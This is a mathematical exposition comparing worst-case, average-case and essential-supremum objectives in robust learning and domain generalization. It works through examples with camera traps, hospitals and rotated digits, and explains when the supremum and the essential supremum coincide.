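# Worst-case and essential-supremum objectives in robust learning

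## Domains, risks and events of probability zero

Robust learning aims to train predictors that keep working when conditions change. For example, a model trained on data from a few hospitals may then be used in many others. A common approach minimises a predictor's largest expected loss over every set of conditions in a stated collection. The essential-supremum objective is similar, but it assumes that conditions come from a probability distribution and ignores events of probability zero.

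### Risk in one domain

A predictor is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a guess at its label $y$. For example, $x$ might be a photograph from a camera trap, a motion-activated camera that ecologists leave in the wild, and $y$ the species in the photograph. A loss function $\ell$ scores each guess against the true label. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

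A domain is one set of conditions under which data arise, such as one camera or one hospital. Mathematically, it is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, write that this distribution changes from one medical centre to the next because staff collect specimens with different methods and chemical batches, and because patients differ in their diets, environments and genes. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, call a domain a "task" and note that "domain" and "environment" are also common terms. Many formulas label a domain $e$, for "environment".

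The risk of $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss on data from that domain:

$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

where $P^e$ is the joint distribution of inputs and labels in $e$. In words: draw a photograph and its true label at random from camera $e$, apply $f$, note the loss, and average over endlessly many such draws. Under the 0–1 loss the risk is simply the probability of a mistake. One predictor has a separate risk in every domain.

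### Why the test comes in other domains

In domain generalization, a model learns from some domains, such as cameras or hospitals, and then predicts in others that supplied no training data. The task arises because nobody can collect training data from every camera or hospital where a model will run. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets built around this kind of problem. Its wildlife dataset holds 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, and no camera supplies both training and test photographs. Its tumour dataset splits five hospitals in the same way.

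The drop in performance can be large. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports an experiment by Schneider and colleagues on 47,279 images from Parks Canada. The best of six networks reached 95.6% accuracy at the training locations and 68.7% at unseen ones, so its risk under the 0–1 loss rose sevenfold, from 0.044 to 0.313. Both figures are averages of domain risks over several locations, and the risk at a single bad location could be well above 0.313. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals". Much of the drop comes from the background, which stays the same across a fixed camera's photographs and which a network can use as a clue to the species.

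The same pattern appears across hospitals, though less dramatically. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish two kinds of kidney cancer. With one of the two underlying image models they tested, balanced accuracy averaged 93.23% when training and test tissue came from the same hospital and 86.03% when they came from different ones. All six studies in the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* had lower performance on outside data, though in one, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%.

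How much worse a predictor performs in a new domain depends on the domain. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained a model at each of three Dutch hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would return or die within a week of discharge. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not. AUROC scores pairs of patients, so it is not a risk in the strict sense. On patients of the Amsterdam academic hospital, the local model scored 76.5% and the two outside models 69.7% and 70.5%. At the Maasstad hospital in Rotterdam, the model from OLVG, a large teaching hospital in Amsterdam, scored 70.5%, close to the local model's 70.9%. Cardiac surgery patients accounted for much of the difference, and Maasstad performs no cardiac surgery.

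### Average case and worst case

Since a predictor has one risk per domain, training needs some way to turn many risks into a single number to minimise. The choice matters because the risks can be widely spread. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, trained a classifier in the ordinary way on 243 cameras from the WILDS wildlife data and computed its risk at 48 others. The mean was 1.31, the median 0.76 and the maximum 5.25. (The loss was not the 0–1 loss, so risks above one are possible.)

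The average-case formulation minimises the mean. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of predictors under consideration and $Q$ for a probability distribution over domains:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[R^e(f)\big].$$

In the older of the two approaches, Blanchard and colleagues assume that a domain is first drawn from one fixed distribution and data are then drawn from that domain. They trace this two-stage model to work by Baxter in 1997. Their predictor also receives the unlabelled inputs of the new domain, which the simpler formula omits.

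The worst-case formulation minimises the largest risk over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of possible domains:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(f).$$

The supremum, $\sup$, is the smallest number that no risk in the set exceeds. It equals the maximum when some domain attains the largest risk, and it is still defined when the risks rise towards a limit without reaching it.

The average-case and worst-case formulations can favor different predictors. Suppose a health system has 100 hospitals, all equally likely under $Q$. Predictor A errs on 5% of patients in 95 hospitals and on 50% in the other five, while predictor B errs on 10% in every hospital. A's average risk is $0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.50=0.0725$, which is lower than B's 0.10, so A is better under the average-case formulation. B is better under the worst-case formulation because its largest risk is 0.10, compared with 0.50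 for A.

Eastwood and colleagues state that predictors that do well on average "provably lack robustness". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that restates the same set-up, says they "can lack robustness". The weaker claim is the correct one, because a predictor with the best average may also do well in every domain. If losses are never negative, a low average also limits how many domains can have high risk, since the share with risk $t$ or more is at most the average divided by $t$. For predictor A and $t=0.50$, this bound is 14.5% of hospitals, while the true share is 5%.

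Koh and colleagues typically judge models by average error when the test domains are new, and by the largest error on any group when the test domains are known groups and only their proportions have changed.

The worst-case formulation is difficult to apply to new test domains. Training data cover finitely many domains, and without some restriction on how domains may differ, we can infer nothing from them about the rest of $\mathcal{E}$. Dwork and colleagues give a simple case in which all the observed populations are identical and an unobserved one differs markedly from them. There is then little reason to expect anything learned from the observed populations to apply to the unobserved one. The formulation is therefore meaningful only once we specify what $\mathcal{E}$ contains and how its members relate to each other.

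### The domain distribution as an added assumption

The worst-case objective depends only on the set $\mathcal{E}$ and the risks. The average-case and essential-supremum objectives also depend on $Q$, the probability distribution over domains.

Eastwood and colleagues explicitly assume that a distribution $Q$ over all domains exists. In medical imaging, they suggest, $Q$ might describe candidate hospitals or possible changes to the set-up of one hospital. The risk $R^e(f)$ of a fixed predictor $f$ is then random, because it depends on which domain $e$ is drawn from $Q$.

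Assuming that $Q$ exists is different from assuming that the training and future domains are independent draws from it. The second assumption makes the training domains informative about later ones, and it can easily fail. The hospitals that share data tend to be large and well funded, while the patients Dwork and colleagues have in mind live in rural areas far from such centres. Their main results therefore do not assume $Q$ and instead let an adversary choose both the training and the test domains. Eastwood and colleagues concede that the WILDS test cameras may not be independent draws from $Q$, because the benchmark's test domains tend to be harder. $Q$ is also usually unknown, so a claim that some domain has probability zero under it is a modelling assumption rather than an observation from the data.

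### Two pictures of probability zero

Whether a domain has probability zero depends on the distribution. Koh and colleagues number the domains in a dataset $1,\dots,D$ and describe the training data as a mixture in which domain $d$ has weight $q_d^{\text{train}}$. In the wildlife dataset, every test camera has training weight zero. Using the training weights as $Q$ would therefore give each test camera probability zero, even though the camera exists and takes photographs. The same camera has positive probability under the test weights.

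The second picture is a single point under a uniform distribution on an interval. An example in Eastwood and colleagues uses images of handwritten digits at different rotations, where each domain is an angle in $[0,2\pi)$. Suppose $Q$ is uniform over these angles. A range of angles of length $\varepsilon$ then has probability $\varepsilon/2\pi$. The angle 1 lies in ranges of every length, however short, so its probability must be zero. The same holds for every other angle, yet every draw produces one of them, so probability zero alone does not determine whether a domain can occur. This is consistent with a total probability of 1 because probabilities add up only over finite or countable collections (those whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and an interval contains too many angles to number.

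The two cases differ because the angles within any positive distance of the angle 1 together have positive probability. The unweighted camera has no such neighbours, since it is an isolated entry on a list.

### Null sets, support, full support and absolute continuity

Four terms from measure theory make these pictures exact.

A null set of a distribution is a set to which the distribution assigns probability zero. For example, the set $\{\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac34\}$ is null under the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$. A statement holds for almost all domains if the exceptions lie in a null set of $Q$, the distribution over domains. A union of countably many null sets is null, but a union of uncountably many need not be, since each point of $[0,1]$ is null under the uniform distribution and together the points make up the whole interval.

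The other notions involving support require knowing which domains are close to each other. This is obvious for rotation angles, but for hospitals someone has to choose a distance. For example, *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats domains as probability distributions and uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much mass must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

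The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set with probability one. In the spaces that matter here, it is also the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. The uniform distribution on the open interval $(0,1)$, viewed on the real line, has support $[0,1]$. A point in the support can therefore have probability zero, as $\tfrac12$ does. The point 2 also has probability zero, but it lies outside the support, along with a small interval around it.

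A distribution has full support if it gives positive probability to every non-empty open set of domains. The uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ has full support when the possible domains are the points of $[0,1]$, but not when they are the points of $[0,2]$. For a finite list of separate cameras, full support means every camera on the list has positive probability.

A distribution $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to a distribution $Q$, written $P\ll Q$, if $P$ gives probability zero to every null set of $Q$. The uniform distribution on $[0,\tfrac12]$ is absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$. The reverse fails because $(\tfrac12,1]$ has probability zero under the first distribution and one half under the second.

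Full support on $[0,1]$ is a weaker condition on $Q$ than absolute continuity of the uniform distribution with respect to $Q$. Absolute continuity implies full support because every non-empty open subset of $[0,1]$ has positive probability under the uniform distribution, and so must have positive probability under $Q$. The converse is false. For example, suppose $Q$ puts positive weight on every rational number between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to one. Then $Q$ has full support, since every open interval in $[0,1]$ contains a rational number. But the set of irrational numbers has probability zero under $Q$ and probability one under the uniform distribution, so the uniform distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$.

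Wang and colleagues apply absolute continuity to the data inside each domain. They require every domain's distribution of features (the numbers an encoder computes from an input) to be absolutely continuous with respect to the average domain, arguing that unrestricted domain generalization is infeasible. If a certain kind of input has probability zero in the average domain, no permitted domain can produce it with positive probability. For example, if each domain is a camera that records a single fixed brightness, and that brightness is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ across cameras, then the average domain is uniform on $[0,1]$. Each camera puts all its probability on one point, which has probability zero in the average domain, so no camera meets the requirement.

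### Three levels of "all" and "almost all"

So far the choice between "all" and "almost all" has concerned whole domains, such as whether a predictor has low risk in every hospital or in every hospital outside some null set of $Q$. The same choice arises for a single input. If each pixel of a photograph can be altered up to a small limit, we can require the predictor to label every altered version correctly, or only almost every version under some distribution over the alterations. A single mislabeled version violates the first requirement, but it doesn't violate the second if it has probability zero. Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to cause mistakes, normally uses the first requirement.

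Events of probability zero also matter when the worst case is taken over whole data distributions. Distributionally robust optimization penalises a predictor for its largest expected loss over an ambiguity set, a set of alternative distributions from which the data might come. If an alternative is absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution, it gives probability zero to every event that the training distribution does. Suppose the training distribution contains daytime and night-time photographs but gives thermal images probability zero. An absolutely continuous alternative can make night-time photographs far more common, but it cannot introduce thermal images. An ambiguity set without that restriction may include distributions made up entirely of thermal images.

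## How the essential supremum differs from the maximum

The worst-case objective needs a bound on the risk that holds in every domain. The essential-supremum objective needs a bound that holds in almost every domain, so the risk may exceed it on a null set of $Q$. This difference can reverse the choice between two predictors.

### Maximum, supremum and essential supremum

Fix a predictor $f$. Its risk can have a supremum without having a maximum. Suppose the domains are cameras numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the risk at camera $n$ is $0.5-0.1/n$. The risks rise from 0.4 towards 0.5 and never reach it, so no camera has the largest risk. The supremum is still 0.5, because it is the smallest upper bound:

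$$\sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(f)=\min\{t: R^e(f)\le t\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}\}.$$

The essential supremum comes from weakening "for every $e$" to "with probability one":

$$\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{e\sim Q}R^e(f)=\inf\{t:\Pr_{e\sim Q}(R^e(f)\le t)=1\}.$$

The infimum, $\inf$, of a set of numbers is the largest number that no member of the set falls below. The essential supremum is the infimum of the bounds on risk that hold with probability one, and it is itself such a bound. To see why, call it $M$ and assume it is finite. For each positive whole number $n$, the domains with risk above $M+1/n$ form a null set. The union of these sets is the set of all domains with risk above $M$, and a union of countably many null sets is null. No smaller bound holds with probability one, because for every $t<M$, the domains with risk above $t$ have positive probability.

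In the rotated digits example, suppose $Q$ is uniform over the angles in $[0,2\pi)$ and a predictor has risk 0.9 at the angle 1 and 0.1 at every other angle. Its maximum and supremum risk are both 0.9, but its essential supremum is 0.1 because a single angle has probability zero. In the numbered cameras example, if camera $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$, the essential supremum is 0.5, the same as the supremum, because for every $t<0.5$ some camera with positive probability has risk above $t$.

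The null set that the essential supremum ignores may differ from one predictor to another. Suppose that for each angle $a$ there is a predictor $f_a$ with risk 1 at $a$ and 0.1 elsewhere. Each predictor has an essential supremum of 0.1 and a supremum of 1. But some predictor fails at every angle, since $f_a$ fails at $a$, so no single null set contains all the failures and could be deleted from the problem at the start.

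Finance has the same two definitions. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) describes a worst-case measure of financial risk, which in its simplest form is the smallest amount of capital that keeps a position from ending below zero in any scenario. Given a reference probability measure, a second version requires only that the position end at or above zero with probability one. The first amount is the supremum of the loss and the second is its essential supremum.

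The essential supremum is defined only relative to a probability measure. *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization* (2021), which works with essential suprema of families of random variables, stresses this dependence and adds that some settings have no natural reference measure. When the domains are hospitals or cameras, the measure to choose is $Q$. Two people who agree on every risk can still disagree about the essential supremum if they disagree about which domains have probability zero.

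### Why the essential supremum is never larger than the supremum

The essential supremum of the risk is at most the supremum, $A=\sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(f)$. No domain in $\mathcal{E}$ has risk above $A$, so the risk is at most $A$ with probability one, and the essential supremum is the smallest number with that property. Eastwood and colleagues give this argument in their appendix.

The argument assumes that every domain drawn from $Q$ lies in $\mathcal{E}$. If $\mathcal{E}$ contained only the hospitals that supplied training data while $Q$ also covered others, the essential supremum under $Q$ could exceed the supremum over $\mathcal{E}$.

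The average risk cannot exceed the essential supremum either, because the risk is at most the essential supremum with probability one. So for every predictor,

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R^e(f)]\ \le\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{e\sim Q}R^e(f)\ \le\ \sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(f).$$

The lowest achievable essential supremum is also no greater than the lowest achievable supremum. If some predictor has a supremum of 0.4, its essential supremum is at most 0.4, so minimising the essential supremum over all predictors gives 0.4 or less. The essential supremum and the supremum are equal, for example, when $\mathcal{E}$ is finite and every domain in it has positive probability. The gap between them can also be as wide as the loss permits. Under the 0–1 loss, a predictor that is always wrong at one angle of probability zero and always right at the others has a supremum of 1 and an essential supremum of 0.

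### The substitution in domain generalization

Eastwood and colleagues start from the worst-case problem with a maximum over all domains. They object that worst-case solutions tend to be overly conservative because the outcomes they guard against are unlikely in practice. Having assumed a distribution $Q$, they replace the maximum and obtain

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{e\sim Q}R^e(f).$$

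They call the difference "subtle but critical" and say that the new objective "can neglect domains of measure zero under $\mathbb{Q}$". In their example, $\mathbb{Q}$ is discrete, meaning it puts all its probability on a finite or countable list of domains. The essential supremum ignores any domain with probability zero, while the maximum still counts it. They treat this as a step towards ignoring improbable domains too, which their quantile risk does.

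Eastwood and colleagues also write that the essential-supremum problem is "no less conservative" than the worst-case one. This is wrong as a general statement. In the discrete-$Q$ case above, if the dropped domain had the highest risk, the objective falls and a different predictor may become the best. The statement does hold wherever the two objectives coincide, which they argue happens under mild conditions.

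They call the ignored domains in the discrete case "impossible", although an event of probability zero may still be possible, as with the rotation angles. *Finding equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) studies games of chance in which a token moves around a graph until it reaches a payoff. In one of these games, the token could stay at its starting point forever, which gives a payoff of zero. The rules allow this, but its probability is zero, so the essential infimum and essential supremum of the payoff both ignore it.

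A paper can also replace the maximum with the essential supremum without using the term. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many domains a learner must sample to do well on new ones. In the introduction, they assume that some classifier has an error of at most, say, 0.3 in every domain. Their formal benchmark is the smallest threshold $\tau$ for which some classifier has zero probability of an error above $\tau$ in a randomly drawn domain. This is the smallest essential supremum that any classifier achieves. A classifier with an error of 1 in a single probability-zero domain could meet this benchmark and still violate the assumption in the introduction.

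### An example with three domains

Suppose there are three domains, A, B and C, with the probabilities and risks below.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability under $Q$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Risk of $f$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Risk of $g$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The maximum is 0.9 for $f$ and 0.4 for $g$, so $g$ is the better predictor under the worst-case objective.

The essential supremum of $f$ is the smallest $t$ for which the risk is at most $t$ with probability 1. If $t$ is at least 0.1 but below 0.3, only domain A satisfies the bound, so the probability is 0.7. At $t=0.3$, domain B also satisfies it, and the probability reaches $0.7+0.3=1$. The essential supremum of $f$ is therefore 0.3. For $g$ it is 0.4, so $f$ is now the better predictor.

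The average risk of $f$ is $0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.3=0.16$, against 0.4 for $g$. If C never occurs, choosing $g$ to guard against it multiplies the average error by 2.5 for no benefit. But $f$ has an error rate of 0.9 on C if it does occur.

Now move 0.001 of probability from A to C, so that the three probabilities are 0.699, 0.3 and 0.001. The average risk of $f$ barely moves:

$$0.699\times0.1+0.3\times0.3+0.001\times0.9=0.1608.$$

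The essential supremum of $f$ jumps to 0.9, because for any $t$ with $0.3 \le t < 0.9$, the risk is at most $t$ with probability only 0.999. Since $g$ stays at 0.4, it becomes the better predictor under the essential supremum as well. The average risk of $f$ after moving probability $p$ from A to C is $0.16+0.8p$, so $f$ would remain better under the average until $p$ reached 0.3.

### Only the null sets of Q matter

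In the original version of the example, A and B had probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If these change to 0.01 and 0.99 and C stays at zero, the average risk of $f$ rises from 0.16 to 0.298, but its essential supremum is still 0.3. On a finite list of domains, the essential supremum is the maximum risk over the domains with positive probability, regardless of how large those probabilities are.

Two distributions with the same null sets give every predictor the same essential supremum. The essential supremum under $Q$ is the smallest number $t$ for which the set of domains with risk above $t$ is null under $Q$, so it depends on $Q$ only through its null sets. If $Q$ and $Q'$ have different null sets, their essential suprema differ for some risk function. Suppose $N$ is null under $Q$ but has positive probability under $Q'$. A risk equal to 1 on $N$ and 0 elsewhere has essential supremum 0 under $Q$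 and 1 under $Q'$.

If $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ ($P\ll Q$), every bound that holds with probability one under $Q$ also holds with probability one under $P$, so the essential supremum under $P$ is no larger than under $Q$. For example, if $Q$ is uniform over all rotation angles and $P$ is uniform over half of them, moving from $Q$ to $P$ can lower the essential supremum but cannot raise it.

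So a health system that spends a year measuring how often each hospital will use a model gains nothing for this objective, unless it learns that a hospital's share is zero or that a share it took to be zero is positive. Brice and colleagues see the indifference to exact probabilities as an advantage, because it lets them analyse systems whose probabilities nobody knows. They illustrate it with a choice between \$1 for certain and a lottery that pays \$40 with probability 1/40 and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected value of \$1. A player who judges each option by the smallest payoff with positive probability takes the certain dollar, and would still take it if the prize were larger or the chance of winning much better. (With payoffs in place of losses, this player is maximising the essential infimum, which is the same thing as minimising the essential supremum of the loss.)

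Optimizing for the worst case seems sensible when the odds are unknown and any loss is a disaster. It is much less attractive when good estimates of the frequencies exist, because it ignores them. A lottery that paid \$40 in 999 cases out of 1,000 would still rank below a certain dollar.

### The jump at probability zero

If C has probability $p$, the essential supremum of $f$ is 0.3 when $p=0$ and 0.9 when $p>0$, whether $p$ is one half or one in a billion. A very rare domain therefore counts as much as a common one.

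Continuous domains behave the same way. Suppose a predictor has risk 0.9 on a range of rotation angles of width $w$ and 0.1 elsewhere, with $Q$ uniform. The essential supremum is 0.9 for any $w > 0$ and drops to 0.1 only when the range is a single angle. The average, $0.1 + 0.8w/(2\pi)$, falls smoothly to 0.1 as $w$ approaches 0.

An arbitrarily small change in $Q$ can make the essential supremum jump up but not down. Let $M$ be the essential supremum under $Q$ and take any $\varepsilon>0$. The domains with risk above $M-\varepsilon$ have some positive probability $\delta$. A change that moves less than $\delta$ of probability leaves some on those domains, so the new essential supremum is still above $M-\varepsilon$. Increases have no similar limit, because an arbitrarily small amount of probability can move to a domain with very high risk.

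Under the essential supremum, the choice between $f$ and $g$ depends only on whether $p$ is exactly zero, so a modeller who rounds 0.001 down to zero picks a different predictor from one who doesn't. The worst-case objective isn't fragile in this way, because the supremum over $\{A,B,C\}$ is 0.9 for $f$ whatever $p$ is.

### Where L^q norms and log-exponential averages lead

Several methods try to cover the ground between the average and the worst case with a single adjustable number. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, do this for perturbations of an input, using the $L^q$ norm. Applied to domain risks, which we take to be non-negative, the norm is

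$$\|R(f)\|_{q}=\big(\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R^e(f)^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the average, and raising $q$ gives high risks more weight. Rice and colleagues identify $q=1$ with random perturbations and $q=\infty$ with adversarial, or worst-case, ones.

The second method takes a scaled logarithm of the mean exponential risk:

$$\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[e^{tR^e(f)}\big].$$

This tends to the average as $t$ falls to zero, and high risks dominate it as $t$ grows.

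Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, point out that as $q$ or $t$ goes to infinity, both methods tend to the essential supremum, which they call "a weaker adversary", rather than to the worst case. They consider random perturbations of each input and then average over the data, but the same reasoning applies to domains. A domain of probability zero adds nothing to an expectation, whatever power its risk is raised to.

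The limit takes only a few lines to prove. Let $M$ be the essential supremum and assume it is finite and positive. Since the risk is at most $M$ with probability one, both expressions are at most $M$. Now choose any $s$ with $0\le s<M$ and let $\delta=\Pr(R^e(f)>s)$, which is positive. Keeping only the domains with risk above $s$ gives

$$\|R(f)\|_q\ \ge\ s\,\delta^{1/q},\qquad \frac1t\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tR^e(f)}\big]\ \ge\ s+\frac{\log\delta}{t}.$$

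As $q$ and $t$ grow, $\delta^{1/q}$ tends to 1 and $(\log\delta)/t$ tends to 0, so both lower bounds tend to $s$. Because $s$ can be as close to $M$ as we like, both expressions tend to $M$.

The values for predictor $f$ in the three-domain example show the two limits. The value for $g$ is 0.4 in every row.

| Objective | C has probability 0 | C has probability 0.001 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average | 0.160 | 0.161 |
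| $L^q$ norm, $q=2$ | 0.184 | 0.187 |
| $L^q$ norm, $q=10$ | 0.266 | 0.451 |
| $L^q$ norm, $q=100$ | 0.296 | 0.840 |
| Log-exponential, $t=10$ | 0.207 | 0.277 |
| Log-exponential, $t=100$ | 0.288 | 0.831 |
| Essential supremum | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| Supremum | 0.900 | 0.900 |

When C has probability zero, the objective for $f$ is at most 0.3 at every $q$ and $t$, and $f$ remains better than $g$. When C has probability 0.001, $f$ has the lower $L^q$ norm up to $q=8$, and $g$ has the lower norm from $q=9$ on. At any fixed $q$ or $t$, the objective changes smoothly as $p$ approaches zero and depends on the sizes of the positive probabilities. Only in the limit as $q$ or $t$ goes to infinity does the objective jump at $p=0$ and stop depending on those sizes.

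As $t$ grows, the log-exponential formula under the full distribution tends to the essential supremum of the loss. Brice and colleagues find the same limit in their games for the equivalent formula, known in finance as the entropic risk measure. In *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) apply the formula to the losses on $N$ training points and find that it tends to the maximum loss. This is consistent with the other results because their average gives each point weight $1/N$, so no point in the sample has probability zero and the essential supremum over the sample is its maximum.

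Getting close to the limit is hard in practice. Robey and colleagues report that the $L^q$ norm is difficult to evaluate during training and that the gradients of the log-exponential objective become unstable for deep networks at large $t$. Li and colleagues show that, for sufficiently regular losses, the largest curvature of the objective grows in proportion to $t$, so the optimiser must take smaller steps. The lower bound above also shows how large $t$ must be. If the worst domain has probability $p$, the log-exponential value falls short of that domain's risk by at most $\log(1/p)/t$. For $p=0.001$ and $t=100$ this is 0.069, which accounts for the 0.831 in the table.

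## When the two objectives give the same value

Since the essential supremum never exceeds the supremum, the two can differ only if some bound below the supremum holds with probability one. Write $A=\sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(f)$. The two are equal for a predictor $f$ exactly when

$$\Pr_{e\sim Q}\big(R^e(f)>t\big)>0\quad\text{for every } t<A.$$

The two objectives give a predictor the same value exactly when the domains where its risk is close to the largest together have positive probability, even if no single one of them does. If this holds for every predictor in $\mathcal{F}$, the objectives are equal on $\mathcal{F}$ and so choose the same predictors.

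The two objectives are equal for any predictor with the same risk in every domain, such as $g$ in the three-domain example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a class of such predictors. Suppose domains differ only in how they alter the input, as when hospitals stain the same kind of tissue in different colours. A function $G(x,e)$, which the thesis calls a domain transformation model, turns an original input $x$ into its version in domain $e$ and leaves the label unchanged. A predictor $f$ is $G$-invariant if, for every $e$, $f(G(x,e))=f(x)$ for almost every $x$. Its risk is then the same in every domain, so the average, the essential supremum and the supremum are equal for any $Q$. For other predictors, whether the two objectives are equal depends on $Q$ and on how the risk varies across domains.

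### Domains on a list

Suppose $\mathcal{E}$ is finite or countable and every domain in it has positive probability. For any $t<A$, some domain has risk above $t$, since otherwise $t$ would be an upper bound smaller than $A$. That domain has positive probability, so the essential supremum is at least $t$. This holds for every $t<A$, so the two objectives are equal. Eastwood and colleagues state this result for discrete sets of domains.

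If one domain has probability zero, the two objectives differ for any predictor whose risk on that domain is strictly above the supremum of its risks on the other domains. In the three-domain example, $f$ has risk 0.9 on C, which has probability zero, so its worst-case risk is 0.9 but its essential supremum is 0.3. If its risk on C were 0.2, both objectives would be 0.3.

The condition that every domain has positive probability cannot hold on an interval, because an interval is uncountable. At most $n$ domains can each have probability $1/n$ or more, so only countably many can have positive probability. Continuous sets of domains therefore need a different argument.

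### Rotated digits and the role of neighbours

Let each domain be a rotation angle $\theta$ in $[0,2\pi)$, let $Q$ be uniform, and suppose a digit classifier has risk

$$R(\theta)=0.1+0.4\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The risk is 0.1 for upright digits, 0.5 for digits on their side and 0.9 for upside-down digits, at $\theta=\pi$. The supremum and the essential supremum are both 0.9, even though the angle $\pi$ has probability zero. Every angle within 0.1 radians of $\pi$ (about six degrees) has risk of at least 0.898, and these angles have probability $0.2/2\pi\approx0.032$. Within 0.01 radians, the risk is at least 0.8999, and the probability is about 0.003. For any value below 0.9, the risk exceeds that value on a range of angles with positive probability, so the essential supremum can't be lower than 0.9.

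The general result, a corollary in Eastwood and colleagues, has two conditions. The risk of each predictor must vary continuously with the domain, and $Q$ must give positive probability to every ball, meaning all the domains within some positive distance of a given one. The proof follows the digits example. Assume $A$ is finite and take any $\varepsilon>0$. By the definition of the supremum, some domain $e_0$ has risk above $A-\varepsilon$. By continuity, there is a ball around $e_0$ in which the risk differs from $R^{e_0}(f)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so throughout the ball

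$$R^e(f)\ \ge\ R^{e_0}(f)-\varepsilon\ >\ A-2\varepsilon.$$

The ball has positive probability, so $A-2\varepsilon$ is not an upper bound that holds with probability one, and the essential supremum is at least $A-2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the essential supremum is at least $A$. It is also at most $A$, so it equals $A$.

The condition on balls is equivalent to full support, because every ball is a non-empty open set and every non-empty open set contains a ball. It is also the weakest condition on $Q$ that makes the two objectives equal for all continuous risks. If it fails, some ball of radius $r$ around a point $e_0$ has probability zero. Let the risk fall steadily from 0.9 at $e_0$ to 0.1 at distance $r$ and stay at 0.1 beyond. This risk is continuous, but its supremum is 0.9 and its essential supremum is 0.1.

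### Does the risk vary continuously?

Whether the risk is continuous depends on the predictor, the loss and the way domains alter the data. Eastwood and colleagues argue that the risk is continuous if the transformation $G$ is continuous in $e$ and the predictor and the loss are continuous too. Rotation qualifies, because the entries of a rotation matrix are sines and cosines of the angle. (They add that the map is linear, which is true of the image but not of the angle. Only continuity matters here.)

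Their proof has a small gap. It picks one distance $\delta$ such that moving the domain by less than $\delta$ changes the loss by less than $\varepsilon$ on every image at once. Continuity only supplies a $\delta$ for each image, and there may be no positive $\delta$ that works for all of them. If the loss is bounded, a standard result (the bounded convergence theorem) closes the gap. If it is unbounded, the risk can be discontinuous. Let $x$ be uniform on $(0,1)$, let the domains be the numbers in $[0,1]$, and let the loss on $x$ in domain $e$ be $\tfrac1e\exp(-x/e)$ for $e>0$ and 0 for $e=0$. For each $x$ the loss is continuous in $e$. The risk, however, is

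$$R^e(f)=\int_0^1 \tfrac1e\,e^{-x/e}\,dx \;=\; 1-\exp(-1/e)\quad\text{for } e>0,\qquad R^0(f)=0.$$

(The power inside the integral has base 2.718… and the domain in its exponent.) As the domain approaches 0, the risk rises towards 1, but at 0 the risk is 0.

The two objectives still agree in this example. The supremum is 1, and the essential supremum under a uniform $Q$ is also 1, because the risk is close to 1 on a range of domains near 0. A sudden drop in the risk at one domain does not break this agreement, so the risk does not need to be fully continuous.

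### Lower semicontinuous risks

The risk is lower semicontinuous if, for every $t$, the set of domains with risk above $t$ is open. This means that if the risk exceeds $t$ in one domain, it also exceeds $t$ in every domain close enough to that one. The risk at a point may be suddenly lower than the risk at nearby points, but not suddenly higher. Every continuous risk is lower semicontinuous.

*Spectral representations of interpolation spaces of reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) includes a lemma that the supremum and essential supremum of a non-negative lower semicontinuous function are equal when every non-empty open set has positive measure. To prove this for the risk, let $M$ be its essential supremum and suppose its supremum were larger. Then the set of domains with risk above $M$ would be non-empty, and by lower semicontinuity it would be open. Full support would therefore give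 it positive probability, which contradicts the fact that the risk is at most $M$ with probability one.

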